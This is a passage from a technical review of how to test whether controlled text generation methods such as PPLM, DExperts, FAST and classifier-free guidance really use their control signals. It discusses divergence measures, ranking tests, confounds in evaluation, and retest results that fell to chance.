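If the K signals are equally common and the only ones of interest, as seven topics might be, this estimates the mutual information itself. If they are a random sample from a larger pool, such as all possible keyword lists, Poole and colleagues show that the estimate's expected value is at most the true value. Leaving each output's own signal out of the inner average gives a second estimate whose expected value is at least the true value, so the true value lies between the two expected values.

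The first estimate cannot exceed ln K, which is 1.95 nats for seven signals. It therefore cannot measure a very strong influence, but it can still be used to test whether the influence is above zero. Seven signals require 49 scoring runs per opening, and each run only processes existing text.

### Influence at each position

The log-ratio also breaks down by position. At each position t, the experimenter compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the signal to the one without it:

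KLₜ = Σ_v p(v | c, s, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · log [ p(v | c, s, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / p(v | s, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the signal raises "troops" from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers all other tokens in proportion, the divergence is 0.14 nats. If the model generated the text with the signal, the divergences at each position add up on average to the divergence for the whole text. This follows from the chain rule, which *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives for a related purpose. The divergences are less noisy than the log-ratio of the sampled tokens because they account for every token the model could have chosen.

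*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This compares both distributions with their average, so it is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2. In the high-divergence samples the researchers inspected, twenty tokens accounted for over 90 per cent of the divergence. An experimenter can read through those tokens to see whether the signal is promoting the right words.

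A divergence of 0.14 nats is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) provides one by changing an ordinary word in a sentence before the text, for example "the hospital's record" to "the school's record". If a control signal changes the predictions less than such a substitution, its influence is weak. Divergence can also be used to test each item in a keyword list. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) removes one token of a prompt at a time and measures the resulting divergence. One token usually had far more influence than the others, and a keyword list could have the same imbalance.

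Plotted against position, influence usually falls. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B write poems of 100 tokens about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then scored the same poems after a reworded request to write the poem and after a request to rate it. Their measure was the absolute difference in each token's probability, which averaged 0.010 for the reworded request and 0.034 for the rating request. The curve they fitted to the second difference is

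0.0427 · e^(−0.0083t) + 0.0016

It fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth. The pattern varied between models. In Gemma and Qwen models, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank but did not close.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tracked the decline over longer texts by placing the same human-written passage after two different prompts and measuring the difference between the model's internal states. In small trained models, this difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt and α is between 0.55 and 0.7, so each doubling of the distance reduced the difference by about a third. One reason is the dilution of attention described earlier.

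The curve can fall even when control is working. Once the text contains a hundred words about soldiers, the model will predict more such words with or without the military bag, because the preceding text already establishes the topic. Xiang found that the prompt's language remained recognisable in freely generated text, even though its direct effect on the internal states faded about as fast as that of a one-word change. The divergence on a neutral, human-written text measures the signal's direct influence. To test whether the topic persists, the experimenter has to let the model generate text and then examine the later part.

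Average curves can also hide brief effects. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning and finds that their divergence is highest near the beginning on average, while individual texts have isolated peaks throughout. A control signal might similarly matter at a few words, and an average or median over positions would hide this.

### Ranking the true signal against others

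A simpler test needs no null signal. For each text with a known signal, the experimenter computes the text's probability under that signal and under several distractors taken from other texts, then counts how often the true signal gives the highest probability. If the model ignores its signal, the true one ranks first by chance 1 time in K, where K is the total number of signals compared.

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, introduced this test for story writing. They collected about 300,000 stories from an online forum where users write in response to a short premise, such as "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest". Their baselines were sequence-to-sequence models, in which an encoder reads the premise and a decoder writes the story. They found that these models largely ignored the premise and behaved like plain language models. They argued that nearby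 words are easier to learn from than the loose connection between a premise and a story, which is similar to the explanation for posterior collapse.

The proposed remedy, the Fusion Model, trains one sequence-to-sequence model, freezes it, and trains a second one that can read the first one's internal states. The second can then focus on what the first failed to learn, including the link to the premise. Perplexity was nearly the same for the Fusion Model (36.6) and a simple combination of two models (36.9). But when people had to match stories to the premises, the Fusion Model improved their accuracy by 7 per cent, while the simple combination did not improve it.

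Comparing perplexities between models could have greatly exaggerated how much the baselines used the premise. A language model that never saw the premise had a perplexity of 51.2, while a sequence-to-sequence model that did had 37.9, a gap of 0.30 nats per word, or roughly 200 nats over an average story. Yet the perplexity of the model that Fan and colleagues trained to write premises implies that an average premise contains only about 118 nats of information. Much of the gap must therefore come from the difference in architecture. Computing both probabilities with a single model avoids this problem.

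For the ranking test, Fan and colleagues scored each of 1,000 stories with its true premise and with nine random ones. A year later, *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on the Fusion Model and on the smallest GPT-2, which had been trained further on the same kind of stories. The scores in the last column are corrected for chance in the same way as the keyword scores.

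| Model and test | True premise ranked first (per cent) | Corrected for chance (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 10 | 0 |
| Fusion Model, original test | 16.3 | 7 |
| Fusion Model, repeated test | 39.8 | 33 |
| GPT-2, repeated test | 80.2 | 78 |

Both models are tiny and long obsolete, but the results still show that a system designed to follow its premise can do so far less than a general language model without any special mechanism. Scores can also be fragile. The Fusion Model's score more than doubled between the two tests, and the original researchers told See and colleagues that changes in their code might be the reason.

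With 1,000 stories, even 16.3 per cent is more than six standard errors above chance, so the Fusion Model did not ignore the premise completely. But a statistically clear effect can still be weak. If the true premise adds only 0.005 nats per word, it makes a 700-word story 33 times as probable and will often rank first. A reader of the model's own stories would not notice an effect that small.

Random distractor premises often differ in genre, so a model can score well by telling science fiction from romance without using any other detail. Distractors from the same genre make a stricter test.

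A model that never receives the signal gives all K versions exactly the same score. If the program lists the true signal first and picks the first maximum, it will report 100 per cent accuracy for this model. It should instead break ties at random or count each tie as 1/K of a correct answer.

### Multiplying the log-ratio while writing

Classifier-free guidance uses the same log-ratio to strengthen a signal. The method comes from image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. At each step, the program calculates the next-token probabilities with and without the signal and samples from

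log p̂(v) = log p(v | s, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) + γ · [ log p(v | c, s, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log p(v | s, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. At γ = 0 the signal has no effect, at γ = 1 the model writes as usual, and higher values exaggerate whatever the signal does. If the signal raises a word from 0.01 to 0.02, its ratio is 2, and γ = 3 gives 0.01 × 2³ = 0.08 before rescaling.

If the model ignores its signal, the term in square brackets is zero for every token. Multiplying it by any γ still gives zero, so guidance cannot make the model use the signal.

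Guidance also cannot correct a wrong response. If the subjects in the earlier example were single tokens, γ = 2 would raise generator A's share of religious texts under the military bag from 40 to 89 per cent. Generator B's share of war texts would rise from 30 to 78 per cent with either bag. If the other bag replaced the no-bag run, B's share would stay at 30 per cent, because guidance would amplify only the difference between the two bags.

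Sanchez and colleagues tested a baseline of this kind with the chatbot GPT4All. The signal was an edited instruction, such as one asking for a sad response, and the baseline was the chatbot's standard instruction. At γ = 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the edited instruction better in 75 per cent of comparisons. The guided answers were no less relevant to the user's question at that setting, but relevance fell from γ = 4 upwards. The share of tasks that one small programming model solved at the first attempt rose from 11.0 to 11.8 per cent at γ = 1.1 but fell to 8.6 per cent at γ = 2.

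They also ranked the vocabulary by log-ratio at each step of a text, which is a useful diagnostic. With the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", the signal promoted words like "dragons" and "Cathedral" and demoted "Queensland" and "1913".

Later work has mostly applied guidance to other kinds of generator. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses random tokens as the null signal for models that refine a whole text at once. *Projected Autoregression* (2026), whose generator predicts continuous vectors before choosing words, gets its best results at guidance strengths between 1.5 and 3.0 and loses diversity above that. According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), few developers use guidance when running large language models. That paper uses guidance during training, where the difference between the two predictions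 helps determine which tokens get credit for a good answer.

Guidance can improve a model's output for reasons other than making it follow the signal more closely. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied models that build an image token by token. With or without the signal, the models strongly favoured repeating the previous token, so always choosing the most likely token produced images of almost a single colour even when the models received the signal. Guidance improved the images by correcting this tendency.

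### Scored text, generated text and closed models

A high log-ratio on existing text does not guarantee that the model will write such text. The ranking test uses human-written stories, so the model predicts each word from a well-written beginning. When the model writes alone, an early mistake can lead it away from the signal. See and colleagues therefore examined generated stories separately. GPT-2 reused more of the premise's words and names than the Fusion Model did, which agrees with the ranking results. But when they restricted sampling to the most probable words, GPT-2 often copied the premise too literally, so a strong influence can make a story worse.

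The scores must also reflect the procedure that produces the output. For PPLM and Keyword2Text, the experimenter needs the probabilities after the method has altered them. If the program samples from only the ten most likely tokens, it can never produce some texts that have a positive probability under the full distribution. Reranking and BOLT's repeated rewriting are harder to score, because the probability of the final text depends on the whole search. For such systems, it is more practical to swap the signals and score the finished outputs.

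Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. A service that returns only the most likely tokens at each step may allow a rough comparison, but a word that the signal makes much more likely can be missing from the list returned without the signal. *PromptNCE* (2026) studies whether a language model can estimate the log-ratio of two texts when prompted to. Such estimates need checking against measured probabilities. Marklová and colleagues cite Hu and Levy (2023), who found that a model's answers about language differ systematically from the probabilities it assigns, and differ more as the question moves away from predicting the next word. A model could also rate a text as an excellent match for its keywords even if it wrote the text without using them.

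## When the requested output comes from something other than the signal

A text can have the requested property even when the control method did not cause it. The opening text may already lead to it, the prompt may name the attribute, or the article the model is summarising may make it likely. In steering experiments, a random change to the model sometimes has as much effect as the computed one. When the classifier that guided the text also scores it, the text may score well without having the property at all.

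### The opening text

*PPLM Revisited*, a 2022 ICLR Blog Track post, compares what the opening text and the bag of words contribute in PPLM. The researchers tried to generate questions, text about machine learning, and questions about machine learning. Two of their openings mention the Iris dataset, a standard teaching example in machine learning.

| Aim | Opening text | Bag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
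| Questions | None | Question words and "?" | No questions |
| Questions | "What" | "?" | Good questions, some without a question mark |
| Machine learning | None | 50 words from a glossary | Technical text, but not about machine learning |
| Machine learning | "The model is trained on the Iris dataset." | None | Text about machine learning |
| Both | "How" | The same 50 words | General questions |
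| Both | "The model was trained on Iris dataset. How" | The same 50 words | Questions about machine learning |

The researchers concluded that a suitable opening text is more effective than a bag of words. They based this on a small set of samples that they inspected themselves, and they give good and bad examples but no counts or blind ratings.

The three experiments also lack a comparison of texts generated with and without a bag from the same opening. A language model will probably turn "What" into a question most of the time even without the "?" bag, so the second row is little evidence of that bag's effect. The last two rows keep the bag fixed, so they show the effect of the opening but not of the bag.

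Separating the effect of the bag of words from that of the opening requires testing a neutral and a topical opening, each with and without the bag. Suppose that without the bag, 5 per cent of texts are about machine learning after the neutral opening and 80 per cent after the topical one, and that with the bag these figures rise to 8 and 85 per cent. Someone who compared only the neutral opening without the bag and the topical opening with it would attribute the whole 80-point difference to the bag, although the opening accounts for 75 of those points.

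PPLM does not ignore its bags. In another experiment, the same researchers used the thousand most common English words as a bag, hoping to make text easier to read. This time they used the same 25 openings with and without the bag. The share of words from the list rose from 61 to 79 per cent with the bag. They kept the best of five samples according to PPLM's own objective, so reranking may explain part of the rise. But the bag contained only lower-case words, and at a large step size the sentences began with lower-case letters, which is hard to explain unless the bag was affecting the text.

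The bag changed the choice of words but did not clearly give the user the easier-to-read text they wanted. The text scored as slightly easier than unsteered text on one readability formula (70.8 against 69, where higher is easier) and harder on another (11.7 against 10.6, where lower is easier).

A bag can also produce a success on paper and the wrong topic on the page. The researchers gave PPLM the words "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance" with no opening text, and most of the output was about sport. A count of texts with at least one listed word would record these as successes, even though three of the four words belong to machine learning. This is the dominance of common words that follows from PPLM's gradient. The researchers countered it by giving each word a weight vᵢ in the objective:

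log p(a | x) = log( v₁ p(w₁) + … + vₖ p(wₖ) )

If "sport" is a hundred times as probable as "classify", a weight of 100 on "classify" gives the two words equal influence. The samples moved closer to technical subjects when the rare words had higher weights, though the evidence is again from inspected samples.

### The attribute name in the input

The retest by Lorandi and Belz may contain a subtler case. Their list of input formats gives PPLM's input as the attribute value, a colon and the opening text, so a request for positive text would begin with something like "Positive: The potato". BOLT, GeDi and several other systems received only the opening text. Dathathri and colleagues designed PPLM so that GPT-2 also receives only the opening, and the attribute acts through the gradient. If GPT-2 received the word "Positive" in the retest, it could have produced positive text without the gradient,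 and PPLM's score would partly reflect prompting.

The listed format suggests this leakage, but Lorandi and Belz do not discuss it. They removed the attribute value from PPLM's outputs before scoring them, which also suggests that the value was part of the text GPT-2 continued.

The scores are inconclusive. On the same openings, PPLM's sentiment accuracy rose from 78.8 per cent in the original paper to 82.2 per cent in the retest. This is slightly surprising, because the retest generated only one sample per input, which ruled out the reranking that had helped PPLM with sentiment. But CAT-PAW, a related method whose listed input contains no attribute name, also improved, from 52.1 to 65.2 per cent on sentiment and from 49.1 to 76.5 per cent on topic. Lorandi and Belz also used different classifiers from the original papers, which could explain changes in either direction.

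PPLM scored 72.1 per cent for topic in the retest, but the usual chance rate of 25 per cent for four topics does not apply to that score. The other leading systems had to write about world news, sport, business, and science and technology. PPLM had suitable bags of words only for science and technology, so the list of topics matches it with that category alone. That was also the easiest category for all the systems. The score should be compared with that of unsteered GPT-2 on the same openings.

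How much an attribute name can affect the output depends on the model. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so "Positive:" may have had little effect. In current models the effect can be large. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering vectors with plain prompts and finds that prompts are still the strongest method on AxBench, a benchmark that tests control over topics.

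*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) shows how to separate the effects of steering and prompting by testing each alone and both together, on summaries written by 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a neutral prompt, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08, where zero is neutral. A prompt that asked for optimism raised this to 0.27, and a steering vector at strength 1 raised it to 0.20. Doubling the steering strength raised it to 0.79.

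In a larger model, Gemma 12B, prompting and steering together reached a sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5. Steering alone required a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. An experimenter who left the request in the prompt and credited the result to the vector would therefore put the strength required at about a third of its true value. Braun and colleagues also found that prompting improves more than steering as models get larger, so leakage through the prompt should matter more as models improve.

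The suspected leakage in PPLM would be easy to test by setting the step size to zero and leaving the name in the input. Any sentiment accuracy above the 50 per cent chance rate would then have to come from the name. A second run could pair the name "Negative" with a gradient towards positive text. If the output turned negative, the name would be the stronger influence.

### Inputs that predict the attribute

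A model can also guess an unstated attribute from the rest of its input. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) studied this at Microsoft using news headlines. They trained BART on 88,596 articles, each prefixed with the control code "short" if its real headline fitted within 55 characters and "long" if it didn't.

A classifier given only the article predicted the length of its headline with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for always answering "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines. The word "petfinder" predicted a short headline, and "usa today" predicted a long one.

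Chai and colleagues then requested both lengths for every test article. The model wrote a headline of the requested length 89.6 per cent of the time when the code matched the original headline, and 64.1 per cent of the time when it did not.

A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose BART follows the code in a share a of cases and otherwise picks a length that suits the article, which agrees with the original headline with probability b. Then

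a + (1 − a) · b = 0.896 when the code matches

a + (1 − a) · (1 − b) = 0.641 when it does not

Adding the two equations gives 1 + a = 1.537, so a is about 0.54 and b about 0.78. On this account, BART used the code in only about half the cases and used the article in the rest. The account is plausible because b is close to the 73 per cent that the separate classifier achieved from the article alone, although a real model probably combines both sources at once.

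With the same b, a model that ignored the code completely would score 78 per cent on matching codes and 22 per cent on mismatching ones. Many test sets take the code from the human-written output, so they contain only matching codes and would make this model look fairly controllable. Requesting every attribute for every input removes this advantage, because the average of 78 and 22 is 50, the chance rate. Reporting the matching and mismatching cases separately also shows how far the model relies on the rest of the input.

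Chai and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the link between article and code in the training data. The first samples training examples with a weight of 1/p(a | x), where p(a | x) is the estimated probability of attribute a given input x, so rare combinations appear more often. If an article has an estimated 10 per cent chance of a short headline, it gets a weight of 10 when paired with a short headline and about 1.1 when paired with a long one.

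The second remedy, feedback aware self-training (FAST), creates the missing combinations:

1. Train a model with control codes in the usual way.
2. For each input, let this model write an output for every code except the original one.
3. Discard the outputs that a classifier or a length check finds not to have the requested attribute.
4. Train the model again on the original and new examples together.

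They tested both remedies on headlines, sentences for summaries of scientific reviews, and search advertisements. The last two tasks had nine attributes each, such as "strength" or "weakness" for the reviews. The table gives the percentage of outputs with the requested attribute.

| Training | Headlines | Reviews | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | 78.0 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Weighted resampling | 79.0 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
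| FAST | 82.5 | 87.1 | 80.5 |

Resampling helped little, perhaps because it repeats the same rare examples many times. FAST worked better, but only with the third step. Between 25 and 40 per cent of the new outputs had the wrong attribute, and keeping them lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points. For headlines, this made the model less accurate than the one with ordinary training. The method also assumes that every attribute makes sense for every input. If there was no author rebuttal, the model may invent one when asked for a sentence about it.

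In the same study, a difference in decoding settings made PPLM appear to reduce accuracy when it had increased it. Without beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in play, the model with control codes scored 70 per cent on reviews. Adding PPLM, and always choosing the most probable next word, raised this to 74.7 per cent. The apparent reduction came from comparing that result with the 76.5 per cent the model scored with beam search but without PPLM.

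### Random vectors in place of computed ones

Steering methods move a model's activations in a computed direction, but the output may change for reasons that have nothing to do with that direction. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, report an example. Their method, SelfControl, resembles PPLM but uses the model's opinion of its own answer as the attribute score. After the model has answered, the program appends a question such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" and calculates

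score = P(Yes) / ( P(Yes) + P(No) )

It then computes the gradient of this score with respect to the stored keys and values of the prompt and moves them in that direction. It searches for a step size that raises the score, and the model generates a new answer. The process can repeat several times.

To find out what the gradient contributed, Cai and colleagues replaced it with random vectors but kept the search over step sizes. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a separate scoring service. Lower scores mean less toxicity.

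| Version | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| Computed gradient | 0.285 | 0.282 |
| Random vectors | 0.264 | 0.296 |

On Llama, the random vectors reduced toxicity more than the gradient did. On Mistral, they achieved 90 per cent of the gradient's reduction. Someone who saw only the first two rows would credit the whole improvement to the gradient.

The search is the most likely explanation. Different step sizes can lead to different answers, and the program keeps one that the model rates highly. Random vectors may mainly supply varied answers to choose from, which would make the method a form of reranking. Cai and colleagues also credit the search, but add that random changes to the activations may themselves bring out the desired behaviour.

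Two further runs could distinguish between these explanations. One would apply random vectors at a fixed step size, without any search. The other would leave the activations unchanged, sample the same number of answers and keep the one with the highest score. It would also help to know the perplexity of the answers under random vectors, since damaged text can have low toxicity too.

The task probably matters as well, because many disturbances could push a model away from a toxic continuation, but few would make it write in a particular style. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector that encourages analogies raised the overall rating of a Gemma model's explanations from about 3.22 to 3.94. Random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22 at every strength from 0 to 2. Subtracting the analogy vector lowered the rating for analogies from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that naturally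 invite them.

This result rules out an effect of vector length alone, but random vectors are a lenient comparison because they are nearly perpendicular to the intended direction. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, or 0.02 for 2,560 dimensions. A random vector therefore moves the activations only about 2 per cent as far along the intended direction as a steering vector of the same length that points exactly that way. Vectors built for other purposes can overlap with the intended direction much more.

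In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Braun and colleagues found that a vector for toxicity also made summaries more negative, while a vector for sentiment hardly changed their toxicity. An experimenter who tested the toxicity vector only with a sentiment classifier would have mistaken it for a sentiment vector, and comparing it with random vectors would not have revealed the mistake.

Several unrelated directions in a model can produce similar style scores, so a vector's success does not show that it is the only direction that stands for a style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares vectors taken from a model's activations with vectors predicted by a trained network. The two kinds were nearly at right angles to each other but imitated authors' styles about equally well. Both had lengths between 18 and 36 per cent of those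 of the activations they modified. Both were also made for this purpose, so the result is not evidence that an arbitrary vector would work.

### The guide as judge

PPLM can use a classifier to push text towards an attribute, and BOLT does so when it controls sentiment. If the same classifier then measures the result, text that it wrongly labels as having the attribute counts as a success.

Suppose 5 per cent of a model's texts are positive, and a classifier accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others. It then accepts 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.75 per cent of all texts. If a program generates texts until the classifier accepts one, its success rate measured with that classifier is 100 per cent, but only 5/9.75, or 51 per cent, of the accepted texts are really positive.

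A second classifier with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would accept 54 per cent of the program's outputs, which is close to the true success rate. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would accept all of them. Gradient methods can do worse than this program because they move the text towards anything that raises the classifier's score, including text it misclassifies. In the extreme case, a classifier with reversed labels would steer every text the wrong way and still score every one as a success.

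Liu and colleagues therefore used the guiding classifier, an external classifier and human annotators to score sentiment when they compared BOLT with other methods. The figures are the percentage of outputs with the requested sentiment.

| System | Guiding classifier | External classifier | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 61.5 | 55.1 | Not tested |
| MuCola | 93.2 | 86.6 | 65.0 |
| Mix&Match | 96.1 | 85.0 | 33.9 |
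| BOLT | 95.8 | 80.1 | 56.7 |

Every system scored lower with the external classifier, and BOLT's score fell the most, by almost 16 points. The guiding classifier ranked Mix&Match first, but the annotators ranked it last. One of its outputs when positive text was requested was "The lake was immense, so billy was brought up and we helped him".

The annotators could also answer "neutral", but the classifiers had to choose between positive and negative. A bland sentence therefore failed with the annotators but could still pass with a classifier, so the drop from 80.1 to 56.7 per cent overstates the external classifier's errors. The comparison between the three systems is fairer because the annotators had the same options for each.

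The external classifier was also only partly independent of the guide. Both build on the language model RoBERTa and learned sentiment from Yelp reviews, so they may make the same mistakes, especially on fragments that look nothing like a review. A better external classifier would differ from the guide in both architecture and training data.

Even then, a new judge's low score may be wrong. Lorandi and Belz scored GeDi with three sentiment classifiers and got 95.0, 97.6 and 81.0 per cent. When they tested the same classifiers on real reviews, the one that had scored GeDi lowest missed 27 per cent of the positive reviews. It may also have missed many of GeDi's positive texts. An experimenter should check each judge on human-written texts with known labels before using it to rank generators.

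FAST has a milder form of the problem, because in two of its three tasks the classifier that filtered the training examples also scored the final outputs. To test how much this mattered, Chai and colleagues filtered with a weaker classifier and kept the original one as judge. Accuracy fell from 87.1 to 86.1 per cent for reviews and from 80.5 to 76.6 per cent for advertisements, compared with 76.5 and 68.1 per cent under ordinary training. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on using the same classifier twice.

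Five professional judges also sorted the advertisements into the nine categories. By this measure, FAST raised accuracy from 52.1 to 58.4 per cent. This gain of 6.3 points is about half the 12.4 points measured with the classifier.

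## Published methods that scored at chance when others ran them

Two of the twelve systems that Lorandi and Belz reran scored almost exactly what a generator would score by ignoring every request. Both had scored above 84 per cent in their original papers. A method can score at chance because it ignores its control signal, because its strength setting was left at zero, or because the model failed to load properly. In both cases, the evidence points to a fault in the rerun.

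### How the retest worked

In September 2023, Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, and found 110 papers that presented a new model or method for controlled text generation. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten of the 44 had public code and trained models. They dropped two of the ten because their topics did not match those of the other systems. They added PPLM and the control-code model CTRL, which most of the papers use as baselines, and the chat models Falcon and LLaMa2.

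The openings came from 5,000 web texts chosen for their neutral sentiment, 1,571 short stories, 625 image captions and the PPLM paper's set of 35. Each system wrote three texts, each with a different random seed, for every combination of opening and requested value, which comes to about 43,000 texts for a system that controls sentiment. Lorandi and Belz ran each team's code as a black box, with what they describe as the default settings from the original papers. Three existing classifiers scored each attribute, and the table gives the average percentage of texts with the requested value.

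| System | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6 | 84.3 |
| DisCup | 91.5 | – |
| GeDi | 91.2 | 84.0 |
| LLaMa2, instruction only | 90.7 | 55.6 |
| Falcon, instruction only | 79.8 | 45.9 |
| PPLM | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| BOLT | 63.6 | – |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1 | 62.0 |
| DExperts | 50.4 | – |
| CTRL | – | 40.6 |
| Chance | 50 | 25 |

The chance rates follow the 1/K rule because the experiment requested each value equally often. The 25 per cent rate does not apply to PPLM, CAT-PAW or CTRL, which lacked a matching signal for some topics.

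Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of the scores with the original paper's scores on the same openings. Five had fallen, and the correlation between old and new scores was 0.31. Without DExperts, the correlation for the other seven pairs is 0.74. The cause of the DExperts result therefore affects how much we can conclude from the retest about published scores in general.

### DExperts

The method comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, a different Liu from the one behind BOLT. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. At each step, both copies and the base model score every possible next token v, and the program combines the scores:

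score(v) = z(v) + α · ( z⁺(v) − z⁻(v) )

Here z is the base model's score, z⁺ the positive copy's and z⁻ the negative copy's. The strength α is 3.2 for a positive request and −3.2 for a negative one. If the positive copy gives "wonderful" four times the probability that the negative copy does, an α of 3.2 multiplies the base model's probability for the word by 4^3.2, or about 84, before rescaling. At α = 0 the two copies have no effect.

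In the original test of DExperts on neutral openings, 94.5 per cent of the texts were positive after a positive request and 3.8 per cent were positive after a negative one, an average accuracy of about 95 per cent. Plain GPT-2 wrote positive texts 50.0 per cent of the time. In the retest, DExperts scored 50.5 per cent on neutral openings from the same collection. With 30,000 texts, the standard error of that score is about 0.3 points, so the result is consistent with at most a very slight effect.

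Given the formula, the method itself is unlikely to ignore the request. With α at 3.2 and −3.2, the two requests can give the same probabilities only if the positive and negative copies make the same predictions, which models trained on opposite kinds of review should not do. Alisa Liu and colleagues also tested openings that worked against the request, and steering produced changes that a method ignoring its signal could not have produced. After one set of openings, GPT-2 wrote no positive continuations, and steering raised the share to 36.4 per cent. After another set, 99.1 per cent of GPT-2's continuations were positive, and steering towards negative text lowered this to 36.0 per cent.

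The test conditions are an unlikely cause too. DisCup, which places trained vectors in front of a fixed GPT-2, scored 92.2 per cent on the same neutral openings, against 94.3 per cent in its original paper. It used the same size of GPT-2 as DExperts, the same limit of 20 on text length and the same three classifiers, so the openings and scoring could reveal sentiment control. A mistake that affected only DExperts, such as mixing up its positive and negative output files, remains possible.

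The most informative clue is in the retest's appendix, where Lorandi and Belz list α as 0.0 for DExperts. If the program ran with that value, GPT-2 generated the texts without any steering, and a score of about 50 per cent was inevitable. The entry could be a misprint, since the original paper's values are 3.2 and −3.2, or a default in the original code that users have to override. Lorandi and Belz point out the large gap between the old and new scores, but they don't explain it or comment on the zero.

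Steering every text towards positive sentiment, whatever the request, would give the same average. Based on the original figures, 94.5 per cent of positive requests would succeed and 5.5 per cent of negative ones. Reporting the scores for positive and negative requests separately would distinguish this mistake from a steering strength of zero.

A same-seed swap would narrow the possibilities further. The experimenter would generate positive and negative versions of a few texts, resetting the seed each time, and then a third version with α explicitly set to zero.

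| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three versions match | The steering is off |
| Positive and negative match, but the third differs | The steering is on but does not follow the request |
| Positive and negative differ as requested | Generation works, so the fault is in the labels or the scoring |
| Positive and negative differ, but not as requested | The signal arrives but does not control sentiment |

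The published texts cannot replace this test. At least some pairs differed, since identical pairs would have scored exactly 50 per cent and the actual scores were slightly higher. But the program may have used different random numbers for the two requests, which would make the texts differ even with the steering off.

### Multi CTG and the 2024 reproduction

Multi CTG controls several attributes at once. It represents texts as points in a shared space, where texts with the same attribute lie near each other. To write a positive text about sport, it searches for a point where the positive and sports regions overlap, then turns that point into a prefix for GPT-2. Gu and colleagues published the method in 2022 and reported 86.7 per cent accuracy for sentiment and 84.8 per cent for topic.

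In the retest, the method scored 50.1 per cent for sentiment and 24.9 per cent for topic, and got both right in 12.5 per cent of the texts. The experiment covered all eight combinations of two sentiments and four topics, so chance is 50 per cent for sentiment, 25 per cent for topic and 12.5 per cent for both. All three scores are within 0.1 points of chance. If unfamiliar openings had only weakened the method's control, it would probably still have scored above chance on at least one attribute.

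The best evidence that Multi CTG can use its signal comes from an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Lorandi and Belz, 2024). They used the released code and trained models to generate five texts from each of the 35 PPLM openings for each combination. They also ran Prior CTG, which the Multi CTG team developed later using the same training data. The table compares the two runs and uses the basic version of Prior CTG for 2024.

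| Measure | Multi CTG, 2024 | Multi CTG, retest | Prior CTG, 2024 | Prior CTG, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy | 84.9 | 50.1 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Topic accuracy | 84.5 | 24.9 | 87.1 | 64.9 |
| Perplexity | 31.5 | 95.7 | 38.3 | 46.7 |

Several conditions changed in the 2024 retest. The systems also had to avoid toxic language, a single classifier judged each attribute, and all the openings came from the PPLM paper, most of them new to both systems. But Prior CTG was retested under the same conditions and kept nearly all of its control over sentiment and much of its control over topic, so the changes are a poor explanation for Multi CTG's complete loss of both.

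Multi CTG's text also got worse, with its perplexity tripling while Prior CTG's rose by about a fifth. The two studies used different models to measure perplexity, but that difference applies to both systems. Multi CTG also fell far behind Prior CTG in the variety of its text. In 2024, an average measure of distinct words and phrases gave 59.2 per cent for Multi CTG and 65.2 per cent for Prior CTG. In the retest, only 13.8 per cent of Multi CTG's three-word sequences were distinct, against 36.3 per cent for Prior CTG. These measures are not comparable between years, but they can be used to compare the two systems within each year.

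This makes a labelling mistake unlikely. Mixing up the requests after Multi CTG generated its texts would have lowered accuracy to chance but left the texts as fluent and varied as before. Something probably went wrong during generation. For example, the part that produces the prefix might have run without its trained weights, so that GPT-2 continued from the same meaningless prefix for every request. This is a guess. A same-seed swap would test part of it by showing whether the prefix changes with the request. Lorandi and Belz do not discuss Multi CTG's chance-level scores, and they leave the system out of their comparison of old and new results.

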